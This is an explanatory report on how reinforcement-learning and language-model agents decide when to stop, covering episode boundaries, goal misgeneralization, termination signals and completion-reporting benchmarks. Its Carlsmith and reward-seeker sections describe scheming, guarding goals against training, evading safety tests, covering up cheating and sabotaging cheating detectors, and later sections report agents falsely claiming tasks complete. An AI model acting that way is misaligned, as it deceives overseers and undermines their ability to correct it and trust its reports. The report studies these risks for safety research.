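G₁∇log π(a₁|s₁) + G₂∇log π(a₂|s₂) + … + Gₙ∇log π(aₙ|sₙ)

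where Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ is the return from step t to the end of the episode.

Each ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction to move θ to make the chosen action more likely, and the return that followed the action determines how far θ moves. The formula comes from differentiating the expected return. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so only the terms for the policy's action probabilities remain in the gradient.

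The formula includes no actions or rewards after step n, so if the tank overflows a minute after the episode ends, the update is the same as if it hadn't overflowed. A learner that bootstraps after a truncation does add an estimate of later rewards, but it builds that estimate from rewards it received inside episodes.

The update can still change what the policy does after the end, because the same θ determines its behavior in every state. Suppose the agent switches the pump on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is a score that starts at 0. If each water level has its own score, the score for a full tank never changes, because the episode ends when the tank fills. In use, this agent runs the pump half the time when the tank is full. If all levels share one score, training raises it because pumping leads to reward at every level below the mark. Once the score reaches 4, the agent runs the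 pump 98% of the time, even when the tank is full, although training never rewarded or penalized anything the agent did with a full tank.

### Three policies with the same return

Suppose every training episode starts with an empty tank and ends when that tank is full. With γ = 0.9 and ten minutes of pumping, these three policies all have the return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, that the prompt policy had earlier:

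| Policy | Return in training | In use, after the tank is full |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank and stop | 0.39 | switches off the pump |
| Fill the tank and keep it full | 0.39 | pumps again whenever the level drops |
| Fill every tank in reach, starting with this one | 0.39 | moves the hose to the neighbor's tank |

A policy that never switches off the pump also has a return of 0.39. All four policies take the same actions until the episode ends, so REINFORCE does not favor any of them.

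Training works against a policy whose wider aims delay its reward. If the agent that fills every tank spends its first minute unrolling a hose toward the neighbor's garden, its return drops to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If it waits until its own tank is full before unrolling the hose, its return doesn't drop.

When several policies fit the training equally well, the reward doesn't determine which one the model learns. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the outcome depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to learn, and on chance effects such as its random initial weights.

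The designer could let the simulation run for another hour after the tank is full, penalize overflow and wasted electricity, and put a second tank within reach. These changes would distinguish the policies in the table. But the longer episode also ends, and the rewards don't determine what the agent should do after that.

### Running a policy past the end of its episodes

Shah and colleagues tested agents on episodes longer than those they had trained on. Their grid world contains apples, monsters and shields. The agent gets a reward of +1 for collecting an apple, −1 for colliding with a monster and 0 for collecting a shield. A shield destroys the next monster that runs into the agent. The best policy mostly collects shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none.

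One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters and didn't make this mistake. It behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

The 25-step agent never earned a reward for picking up a shield, so its training did contain the information it needed, but always preferring shields worked well enough within 25 steps. As with the tank, the agent's success put it in a situation that its training had hardly covered.

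A policy can also work well long after its training episodes would have ended. Pardo and colleagues used partial-episode bootstrapping to train a hopping robot on episodes of only 200 steps, and it could then hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. Unlike the robot that dived forward just before its time limit, it had no clock, so it had no direct way to tell when it had reached step 200. A policy can act on a time limit only if its observations indicate how close the limit is.

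In both experiments, training episodes ended at a step limit. In *fill the tank*, they end when the agent succeeds, so it never has to act with a full tank. Someone could easily test this case by training an agent on such episodes and then leaving the simulator running after the tank is full, but there seems to be no well-known experiment that does so. The three policies are therefore behaviors that training doesn't rule out, not observations of trained agents.

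If an agent keeps learning in use, what happens after the tank is full affects its updates, so it could learn to stop overrunning, but only if the damage isn't permanent. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that learned without resets. It earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time afterward. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing, usually six to nine. When the researchers let the regrowth rate fall to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and could never recover.

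### What training scores and what the policy pursues

People use "goal" for two different things. A *success metric* is the quantity that scores outcomes, which in reinforcement learning is the reward. *Target states* are the states the learned policy steers toward. The metric shapes the target states during training. If learning then stops, the metric has no further influence, and the agent keeps pursuing whatever target states it has acquired.

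*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that an agent's target state can differ from its success metric. In one experiment, the agent got a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and still made its way competently to the end of the level, which was its target state. The agent failed less often when some of the training levels had the coin in a random place.

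*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests behavior closer to overrunning. A simulated mouse collects keys and opens chests. The test levels that reveal its goal have at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has probably kept collecting them after they stopped being useful. The researchers counted keys to check whether policies with low returns were competently pursuing the wrong goal or failing at everything. The counts suggested that they were competently pursuing the wrong goal.

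The pump agent received a single reward when the water reached the mark, and the episode ended there. The target state the policy learned could be that the agent has filled this tank, that this tank is full, or that every tank is full. The ending was part of how the designer added up rewards, and it carries over only if the policy happens to learn a target state that also has an end.

Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to an agent when its behavior is consistent with that goal, whether or not the agent represents it internally. Saying that an agent has a target state therefore doesn't have to imply that it wants anything.

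### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, needed a precise definition of an episode for a question about more capable systems. He asks whether an AI might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, so it matters where the episode ends. He distinguishes two concepts:

- **The incentivized episode** is the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this span can't exceed six months, because no update could have depended on anything that happened later. It may be much shorter.
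- **The intuitive episode** is whatever natural-looking unit the designer decides to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

A designer may wrongly assume that training pushes an agent to earn reward only within what the designer calls an episode. Suppose the pump agent's designer calls each day an episode but doesn't reset the tank overnight. Water left in the tank in the evening then earns a reward the next morning, and whether training pushes the agent to leave some depends on the algorithm. In Carlsmith's example, someone might call a language model's prediction of a single word fragment an episode, but as he understands it, training also pushes the model to do computations early in a text that help it predict later fragments.

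A commenter on one of the sections Carlsmith published online objected that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. Its definition specifies which events cause the updates but not which concerns the updates encourage, and those may include a concern for much later events. The commenter imagines a designer with excellent tools for reading a model's internal workings, who rewards any pattern that indicates concern for the distant future. All the rewards arrive within the episode, yet the designer is training the model to have a beyond-episode goal. The commenter concludes that it would be misleading to say this training puts no direct pressure on the model to have that goal.

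The commenter would prefer the term "incentiviz*ing* episode" and thinks what matters is how reliably two things go together. For example, keeping x small also keeps x² small, so it makes no difference which one we control directly.

Both sides agree that later events can't influence the update. Carlsmith also accepts that a long-term goal might earn more reward within the episode than a short-term one, and that designers might try to bring this about. But the objection weakens any inference from "training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about later events" to "the model probably won't care about them". If an inspector rewards the pump agent at noon for having set a timer for tomorrow's refill, tomorrow's water can't affect the update, but an agent that cares about tomorrow's water would do well.

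### Sacrificing reward for a successor

Carlsmith uses an example to show how hard it can be to tell where the incentivized episode ends. Each day counts as an episode, and each day the agent can either take 1 for itself (defect) or give 10 to the next day's agent (cooperate). An agent that cares only about its own day should defect.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran a test of this kind with smaller rewards. Cooperating costs the agent 1/2 now and adds 1 to its reward at the next step. A pump agent would face the same choice if it could spend part of today's reward on cleaning a filter for tomorrow. The rewards are:

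| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −1/2. But at any single step, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so that the learner counted only its immediate reward, and didn't let it observe its previous action. They wanted it to defect, because they were testing whether a learner designed to be short-sighted really is.

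| Learner | What it learned |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | almost always to defect |
| REINFORCE with population-based training | often to cooperate, with a large population and frequent selection |
| Q-learning, ordinary start | to defect |
| Q-learning, special start | mostly to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs |

REINFORCE defects because its policy gradient counts only the immediate reward. Let d be the probability of defecting, set by a score x as in the pump example. On average, the immediate reward pushes x up by d(1 − d)/2. Counting the next step's reward too would push x down by d(1 − d), leaving a net push of −d(1 − d)/2, so ending the sum after one step reverses the direction of learning.

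Carlsmith wonders whether an agent might still learn to cooperate because days that start with receiving a generous gift go unusually well. In this test, the gift reinforces whatever the agent does next. The agent chooses without knowing its previous action, so these effects cancel out on average.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action earns and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues' version used the average of past rewards and chose at random one time in ten. An agent that has been cooperating therefore usually cooperates again, which earns 0. If it switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 the first time and −1/2 for each defection after that, which lowers the average for defecting until the agent returns to cooperating. In the runs that cooperated, the two averages stayed almost equal, at about −0.07. The averages included only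 immediate rewards, but the agent's past choices affected which rewards went into each one.

The Q-learning result is fragile. It appeared only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad experience with defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated.

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Krueger and colleagues identify two ways this can favor cooperation. If selection happens after several steps, it depends on the reward at the last step, which is higher for a learner that cooperated at the step before. Even if selection happens after every step, a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so it tends to have a higher reward. When they replaced this selection with a second layer of REINFORCE, which lacks the second effect, cooperation appeared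 only when the interval between that layer's updates was longer than one step.

They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the short-sighted learners in most settings, and no Q-learning run still cooperated most of the time. But the remedy didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the system better at predicting clicks but changed the users and their interests faster.

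The choice between cooperating and defecting is a toy problem, and each REINFORCE policy had only one adjustable number. But the experiment still shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore later episodes. Any selection among trained agents can have a similar effect, including researchers' choice of which training methods to keep. Carlsmith expects that kind of selection to be much weaker than gradient descent.

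### How a goal could come to extend beyond the episode

Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire a beyond-episode goal. In the simpler one, the goal arises by itself and training fails to remove it. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might learn to pursue coins over all time, because this works just as well in training as pursuing coins within the episode. He calls such a goal *training-game-independent* because it doesn't arise as a means of "playing the training game", or deliberately aiming for reward in training.

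In favor of this possibility, he argues that goals don't have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a math problem may still care whether it gets solved after that. On the other hand, training penalizes the goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within the next century, it will score lower.

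Designers can remove goals that extend past the episode by offering the model a chance to give up coins now for more coins after the episode, and penalizing it for accepting. But this is reliable only before the model understands how its training works. After that, it might refuse the offer so that training doesn't change its long-term goal.

A model may also measure time differently from its designers. It might learn a limit on simulated steps or mouse clicks, which needn't match any fixed amount of calendar time. Suppose the pump agent learns to finish within 60 steps, and each step in training lasts a minute. If the real controller acts once an hour, those 60 steps take two and a half days. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty about how models measure time makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely.

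The other possibility is that gradient descent lengthens the model's time horizon *because* doing so improves its performance in training. A model with a suitable long-term goal might aim for high reward now in order to gain power later, and so score better than it did with its old goal. Carlsmith calls this kind of goal *training-game-dependent*. But gradient descent makes small changes, and each has to raise the reward. Making a model's curiosity extend slightly further into the future probably wouldn't turn it into a schemer. Carlsmith compares this to making a tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, which is unlikely to make him devote his life to the distant future. Carlsmith still doesn't rule the possibility out, because people have poor intuitions about what many small changes can achieve, as when they doubted that eyes could evolve.

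The length of the training episodes may also matter. According to Carlsmith, month-long episodes put no more direct pressure on a model to care about the far future than five-minute ones do. But he suspects they make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to thinking about long-term consequences.

Developers may also want an AI to pursue long-term goals but be unable to wait for the results. A company that wants an AI to maximize next year's profit can't run thousands of year-long episodes, so it might reward actions that look likely to be profitable. Carlsmith warns that judging actions this way is noisier than measuring real results and could reinforce a long-term goal other than the one the company intended.

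He personally estimates the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than a human, understands its situation, and has been trained with standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks. This estimate depends on much more than whether the model has a beyond-episode goal.

### Which rewards would a reward-seeker want?

A model might also learn to pursue reward itself, and the rewards it pursues could cover less than an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes models that care only about the return credited to a single action. Such a model would usually behave like one that pursues reward over the whole episode, but might be less likely to try to take over.

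A model could also pursue reward beyond the current episode. A 2026 forum post compares models that pursue reward only in the current episode with models that also pursue it in later ones, such as reward for every copy that shares their weights. It suggests that the second kind may arise first, because the texts a model learns from tend to treat all copies of an AI as one individual. As weak evidence, it cites a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. When asked to write instructions for detecting such cheating, the model quietly made them less effective, even though nobody would use them in that episode.

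Whether training removes this wider concern depends on whether episodes interact. In one method, a model has to confess to any cheating in a separate episode after the main one. A model that cares about later rewards might cover up the cheating so that developers don't prevent it in future, and it would then score badly on the confession. Similarly, when several copies work on the same software and each is rewarded for its own part, a copy that stops to help the others loses reward. According to the post, current training seems to contain few such interactions, so the wider concern could survive without being hidden.

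If interactions become more common, training might narrow the model's concern to the current episode. This may take only a small change to the model, since it would still be pursuing reward. Or the model might learn to act as if it cared only about the current episode, so that training doesn't change its goal. According to the post, this is harder, because the model has to understand the training process and pass up easy opportunities to help its other copies. But a model that succeeds is more likely to pass its developers' safety tests.

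For models in the near future, the post's tentative credences are:

| What the reward-seeking model pursues | Credence |
|---|---|
| Reward in the current episode only | 55% |
| Reward in later episodes too, while guarding this goal | 25% |
| Reward in later episodes too, without guarding this goal | 20% |

These numbers are subjective estimates. They compare only these three types and don't cover how likely a model is to pursue reward at all. It may also be hard to identify the type from a model's behavior. Some people who saw the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model near the end of a training run concluded that it just wanted reward in the current episode. One of the researchers who had studied that reasoning disagreed and said the evidence doesn't show what kind of model o3 is.

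## How does a language-model agent decide that it has finished?

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program called a runtime, and the two work in a loop. The runtime sends the model the task and the history so far. The model replies with text, a tool call or both. A tool call is a request to run a piece of software, such as a function that switches on the pump. The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model.

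This loop has no built-in end, so the runtime needs a rule for whether to continue after each reply. Most rules rely on a completion signal that the model produces.

### The signals that end the loop

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks, which are software packages that supply such a loop. In 13 of them, the runtime normally stops in response to something the model generates. In three, the framework's own code determines when to stop. The documentation for the remaining framework, CrewAI, mentions a limit on steps but doesn't explain how a run normally ends.

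| Signal | Frameworks that use it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK | The model wrote text and requested no action |
| A call to a "final answer" or "finish" tool | smolagents, Google ADK | The model declared the task finished |
| A fixed phrase in the reply | CAMEL, AutoGen | The model wrote the phrase |
| A condition in the developer's code | LlamaIndex, Dify | The condition held in the data the code checked |
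| A limit on steps or budget | Semantic Kernel, Vercel AI SDK | The agent used up its allowance |

A reply without a tool call is weak evidence that the agent has finished, because the model can produce one by accident. Suppose the pump agent writes "The tank is six tenths full, so I'll keep checking" but doesn't request the next gauge reading. The loop ends with the pump still running. In a test with simulated users, Wang and colleagues found that 45.5% of runs under this rule stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted, and the user had nothing to add.

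OpenHands, a runtime for coding agents, marks a run as "finished" when the model replies with text and no tool call. Its code defines that status as having completed the current task, and it has a separate status for agents that are stuck. A run logged as finished may therefore be one in which the model stopped calling tools without completing the task.

A dedicated final call is more deliberate, since the model can't make one by leaving something out. But it shows only what the model concluded, which may not match the actual water level. A fixed phrase has the same weakness, and the model may also omit it. In Wang and colleagues' test, a runtime that relied on stage markers in the text had a task completion rate 13 percentage points lower than one that stopped when there was no tool call. Of the runs with markers, 1.6% ended because of a premature claim of completion and 22.7% because of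 a missing marker. Only the agents with markers had extra instructions about reporting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

A condition in code can be good evidence that a task is finished if it checks the right fact. For the tank, the runtime could read the float gauge after every step and stop the agent once the gauge shows that the water has reached the mark. But developers have to write such a condition for each task, and a stuck gauge would make it fail.

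An agent that stops because it reached a step limit may or may not have finished its task. The default limit is 20 steps in the Vercel AI SDK, five in Semantic Kernel and 500 in OpenHands. In reinforcement learning terms, such a limit truncates the run, and a runtime that reports this as a success makes the same mistake as a learner that treats a time-out as a termination.

Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover a range of designs, so 13 out of 17 isn't an estimate of the proportion across all agent software. The count may also become outdated, because frameworks change their defaults.

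### When the agent has to notice success itself

Researchers usually test agents in simulated environments, which differ in how a task ends. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) reports that most environments require the agent to take a special final action once it has reached the goal. Others detect the goal state and end the task themselves, which makes the task easier because the agent doesn't have to recognize success. For example, an agent that always succeeds in a simulator that stops when a tank's water reaches the mark may still be unable to tell when a real tank is full.

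Hartmann and Koller also distinguish goals to reach a state of the world from goals to answer a question. When the goal is to answer a question, submitting the right answer both achieves the goal and declares that the agent has finished. When the goal is to fill a tank, the agent can declare that it has finished before the tank is full, or fill the tank without declaring that it has finished.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored whether an agent reached its goal separately from whether it correctly reported doing so. They tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The agent saw only images from its own viewpoint and got no message about whether an action had worked. It had to end with a report, which a program compared with the hidden state of the simulation. An agent that turned on the lamp and then wandered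 until it ran out of steps got credit for reaching the goal but not for reporting it. Many benchmarks would give it the same score as an agent that never found the lamp.

| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 30.7% | 26.4% |
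| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but InternVL correctly reported fewer than half of its successes. That share was even lower on the simplest tasks, where the agent only had to click on an object already in view. InternVL clicked on the right object 79.2% of the time but both clicked and reported correctly only 16.0% of the time. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL reached fewer goals than the standard version but correctly reported more of them.

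A small gap between the two columns doesn't prove good judgment. An agent that always reported success would have no gap on tasks with a goal to reach, because its report would be right whenever it had succeeded. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted false reports, which were common for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4. InternVL and the standard Qwen3-VL more often ran out of steps without reporting anything.

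The agents might have reported badly on whether they had finished only because they couldn't tell whether their actions had worked. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave them feedback on each action. The agents generally reached more goals, but reporting improved only for models whose reports already tracked the state of the world. So recognizing that a task is finished seems to be partly a separate skill from completing it.

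### Premature stopping and overrunning

Premature stopping means ending work before the completion condition holds, and overrunning means acting on the task after it holds. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a taxonomy of agent failures, as "premature termination" and "termination miss". It lists "step loop", repeating earlier steps without a reason, as a separate failure. Suppose an agent has to pump water into a tank up to a mark. It stops prematurely if it switches the pump off halfway, and it overruns if it leaves the pump on after the water reaches the mark. If it keeps sending the same failed command, it is in a step loop, whether or not the tank is full.

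Bi and colleagues' dataset can't show how common these failures are, because they created it by inserting failures into successful runs. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) provides figures from everyday use. Over three weeks, eight blind participants gave 1,258 commands in ordinary, spoken-style language to an agent that operated Windows programs such as Word and Excel. GPT-5 controlled the agent during the study, and the researchers later reran the commands with four other models. The agent had to output "done" when it finished a task.

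GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 431, meaning it carried out at least one required step but didn't finish the task. Termination failures occurred in 76 of those 431 attempts, which is 17.6% of them and about 6% of all the commands. Across all five models, termination failures occurred in 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts, or 19.1%.

The category combines stopping too early, continuing without any meaningful change and repeating the same action, so these percentages don't show how much of the problem was overrunning. In one clear case of overrunning, the agent created a new sheet in Excel but didn't output "done". It kept activating the control for new sheets and added sheets that nobody needed. Unlike an extra check, each of these steps changed the finished work.

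Kodandaram and colleagues counted another late mistake separately. When asked to save a Word file as a PDF, the agent opened the export menu and selected the PDF format but never clicked the final Save button, so no PDF was created. In such tasks, an agent can complete most of the steps without producing any part of the result, so the number of completed steps doesn't reliably show whether it should stop.

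The results come from eight people who chose their own tasks. Some avoided sensitive tasks, and some gave up on types of task that had failed before. GPT-5 is also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

### How well agents report their progress

An agent that misjudges whether it has finished might still know roughly how far it has got. Wang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with problems such as a faulty phone connection. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partway through, or completed. A program worked out the correct stage from the state of the simulation. Until that state first changed, the program accepted either of the first two tags, because the state doesn't show whether the agent has all the information it needs.

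| Model | Correct before acting | Correct partway through | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were nearly always wrong once work was under way. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82–90% of the readable wrong tags were for a stage the agent had already left. This is like the pump agent reporting "ready to start" when the tank is half full. The other 10–18% marked the work as complete too early.

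Newer models did much better partway through a task but often failed to recognize when it was finished. When GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong tag after completion, the tag always named an earlier stage. They may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. Astra never reported completion before such a confirmation, although it had 42 chances to do so, excluding tasks that ended with a transfer to a human. If an owner regards a repair as finished only once the customer agrees, some of these tags were reasonable. However, Wang and colleagues detected confirmations by searching for keywords, and they don't claim that caution explains the pattern.

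Correct tags are also useless if the runtime can't parse them. Astra put its tags inside a wrapper that the strict parser rejected, so it scored zero at every stage under the strict rules. The table gives its results with the wrapper removed. Four of the 11 models tested on the full set of phone-service tasks usually left the tag out.

In a version of the benchmark without a simulated customer, the agent ends the run itself by calling a "done" tool. One GPT model called it when the connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. Runs that ended with this call scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks for GPT-4.1 and on 30 of 114 for GPT-5.5. The call is therefore weak evidence that the task is complete, although a score of zero doesn't by itself prove that the model falsely claimed success.

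Conversations on τ²-bench reach each stage at different times, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scenarios with fixed histories and asked models to continue from set points. Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported significantly more reliably after completion than before it. But in these scenarios, most failures before completion were missing reports or tool calls in place of reports, rather than reports of the wrong stage. Telling the model the correct stage didn't generally close the gap. Adding a reminder improved accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points.

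Across nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers changed the scenarios by removing the tool for a remaining step and assigning that step to another system. The task was just as unfinished as before. Some models may have been reporting that their own part was over. To an owner waiting for a full tank, that is different from saying that the tank is full, but a runtime that reads "completed" can't distinguish between the two.

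### Reading "was building" as "built"

An agent has to judge its progress partly from a written history of what it has done. Because filling a tank is one of Vendler's accomplishments, the agent has to distinguish "was filling the tank" from "filled the tank". Ma and Miyao tested whether language models draw this distinction. They gave each model a sentence and asked whether a second sentence was true, false or unknown. There were 400 items in four equal groups:

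| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo. | The carpenter built a gazebo. | unknown |
| The same, with a storm that wrecks the gazebo | The carpenter built a gazebo. | false |
| The athletes were running on the track. | The athletes ran on the track. | true |
| The same, with hail that interrupts the run | The athletes ran on the track. | true |

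They tested seven models with openly available weights and 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They instructed the models to reason as strict logicians and make no common-sense assumptions. On items like the first one, six models answered "true" 94% to 100% of the time, and the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 53% of the time.

All seven models were right on at least 97% of the uninterrupted running items. But a model that turned every "was doing" into "did" would do as well, and most of the seven seem to have followed roughly that rule. They correctly answered "false" on only 3% to 47% of the interrupted building items, even though those items mentioned the storm. Some of their other answers may have been "unknown", which also counted as wrong.

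Ma and Miyao then tried three other prompts. One explained the linguistic rule, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third told it to imagine ways the event might have been interrupted. In the table, "false completion" is how often a model answered "true" on items about building something that was left unfinished. "Running correct" is its accuracy on items about uninterrupted running.

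| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: false completion | Llama-3.1-8B: running correct | Qwen2.5-7B: false completion | Qwen2.5-7B: running correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 98% | 98% | 53% | 97% |
| Linguistic rule | 45% | 99% | 9% | 72% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 33% | 65% | 3% | 37% |
| Imagined interruptions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The linguistic rule helped Llama without any loss on the running items, but it only reduced Mistral's false completions from 97% to 94%. Prompting the models to imagine interruptions stopped Llama and Qwen from assuming completion, but it also stopped them from correctly concluding that athletes who were running had run. A prompt like this could make a pump agent disregard any record of its own work, so that it would run too long instead of stopping too early.

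Ma and Miyao suggest that models represent the difference between a process and its result, but that a strong expectation of success overrides that distinction. Their evidence is thin because they measured the representations in BERT, an older model that wasn't among the seven models, and because the correlation they found rests on only four classes of verb.

The seven models are small and old by the standards of 2026. Size made a large difference within the Qwen2.5 family. The 1.5-billion-parameter version always answered as if the action was complete, while the 32-billion-parameter version correctly answered "unknown" on 91% of the unfinished building items. The test also used isolated English sentences built from templates, with no agent deciding whether to stop a task. It shows one way an agent could misread its own log, but not that today's leading agents do so.

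### Accepting "complete" only with evidence

A runtime can ask the agent to prove its claim instead of relying on its judgment. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes evidence-carrying termination, in which the agent may propose to finish but an ordinary program with fixed rules decides. The program compares three documents:

- **The contract** lists the answers the task requires, what and when they must refer to, and which calculations the agent may use. The agent doesn't write it.
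- **The ledger** records each tool call and its result.
- **The certificate** comes from the agent. For every answer, it names the supporting records and the calculation that leads from them to the answer.

Suppose the owner wants to know how far the water rose between nine and ten. The agent's certificate gives the answer as six tenths, cites the two gauge readings and names subtraction as the calculation. The program then checks that:

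1. the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger;
2. it includes every required answer and no forbidden extras;
3. the cited readings exist, the tool calls succeeded, and the readings are for this tank at nine and ten;
4. the contract allows subtraction;
5. subtracting one reading from the other again gives six tenths, within the permitted tolerance.

If any check fails, the program rejects the claim and reports the reason, and the agent has to continue. A reading from the neighbor's tank would fail the third check, even if the answer looked plausible.

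Liu first tested the method on fixed records from 36 artificial tasks, such as looking up a value or adding up figures. He introduced eight kinds of fault into each task, including missing answers and altered values, to create 288 cases in which the agent shouldn't stop. In a second test, live agents started from either finished or unfinished work on 22 tasks, with three runs from each starting point. He compared the method with an existing program for judging completion, the same program with its usual controller, and a language model that read the full record.

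| What decides when to stop | Faulty cases accepted (of 288) | Unfinished runs ended too early (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 252 | 47 | 84 |
| Existing program with controller | not tested | 40 | 92 |
| Language model reading the record | 56 | 18 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

Liu also checked that the method accepts good work, since a rule that never let an agent finish would avoid premature stopping too. The method accepted all 36 fault-free records in the first test, while the language model refused 18 of them. In the live test, agents using the method completed slightly more tasks with adequate support than agents using the existing program and its controller. With the method, each run took about 0.9 more decision turns and 4,653 more tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and cost about a quarter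 of a cent more.

Liu designed the faults in the 288 faulty cases to match the rules that the program checks, so the perfect score on them is less impressive than it looks. The live test is better evidence, and it included three kinds of fault that weren't in the first test. In those runs, the method never stopped too early in 18 attempts, while the existing program with its controller did so six times. But these are small numbers from artificial tasks.

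The method certifies only that the record meets the contract, and the record can be wrong. If the float gauge sticks at the high end, the ledger will record a full tank, and the program will accept the certificate even if the tank is half empty. The contract can also omit a requirement, such as turning the pump off, so an agent can finish correctly and leave the pump running. The program also can't check whether an essay is persuasive or a garden is tidy, because it can only repeat calculations from a fixed list, such as sums, differences and rankings.

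Evidence-carrying termination also does little to prevent overrunning. It keeps an agent from stopping without evidence, but it doesn't make the agent propose to stop once it has enough. An agent like the Excel one, which created the sheet but never output "done", could keep adding sheets until it reached its step limit.

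## What does training teach a language model about when to stop?

Training partly determines whether an agent proposes to stop once it has enough evidence. A language model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks a response as finished. During reinforcement learning, developers have the model write many responses, grade them, and adjust the model to make higher-graded responses more likely. The model therefore learns when to produce the end-of-sequence token from the same rewards that teach it to answer questions.

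### A response as an episode

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the usual formal model. The state is the prompt plus everything the language model has written so far, and each action adds one token. The end-of-sequence token leads to an absorbing state with no further reward. The grader assigns a reward only at that last step, and every earlier token gets a reward of 0.

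In a pump simulator, the environment can end the episode when the water reaches the mark. A language model ends its own episodes by producing an end token, so its policy determines how long they last, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. The token is both an action and a completion signal, and the model has to learn when to use it.

Suppose the owner asks a language model how long to run the pump. The tank needs 600 liters and the pump delivers 20 liters a minute, so the answer is 30 minutes. The grader gives a reward of 1 if the finished response has the right answer and 0 otherwise. The model may write "30 minutes" after 200 tokens, but it gets no reward until it ends the response, and it can still change the answer before then.

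### What an extra token costs

Here are three ways the model might answer, with invented probabilities of being right. The last three columns give the expected reward, minus any charge for tokens:

| Plan | Tokens | Chance of being right | Tokens free | 0.00001 per token | 0.001 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 50 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.5995 | 0.55 |
| Work it out | 500 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.945 | 0.45 |
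| Work it out and recheck | 2,000 | 96% | 0.96 | 0.94 | −1.04 |

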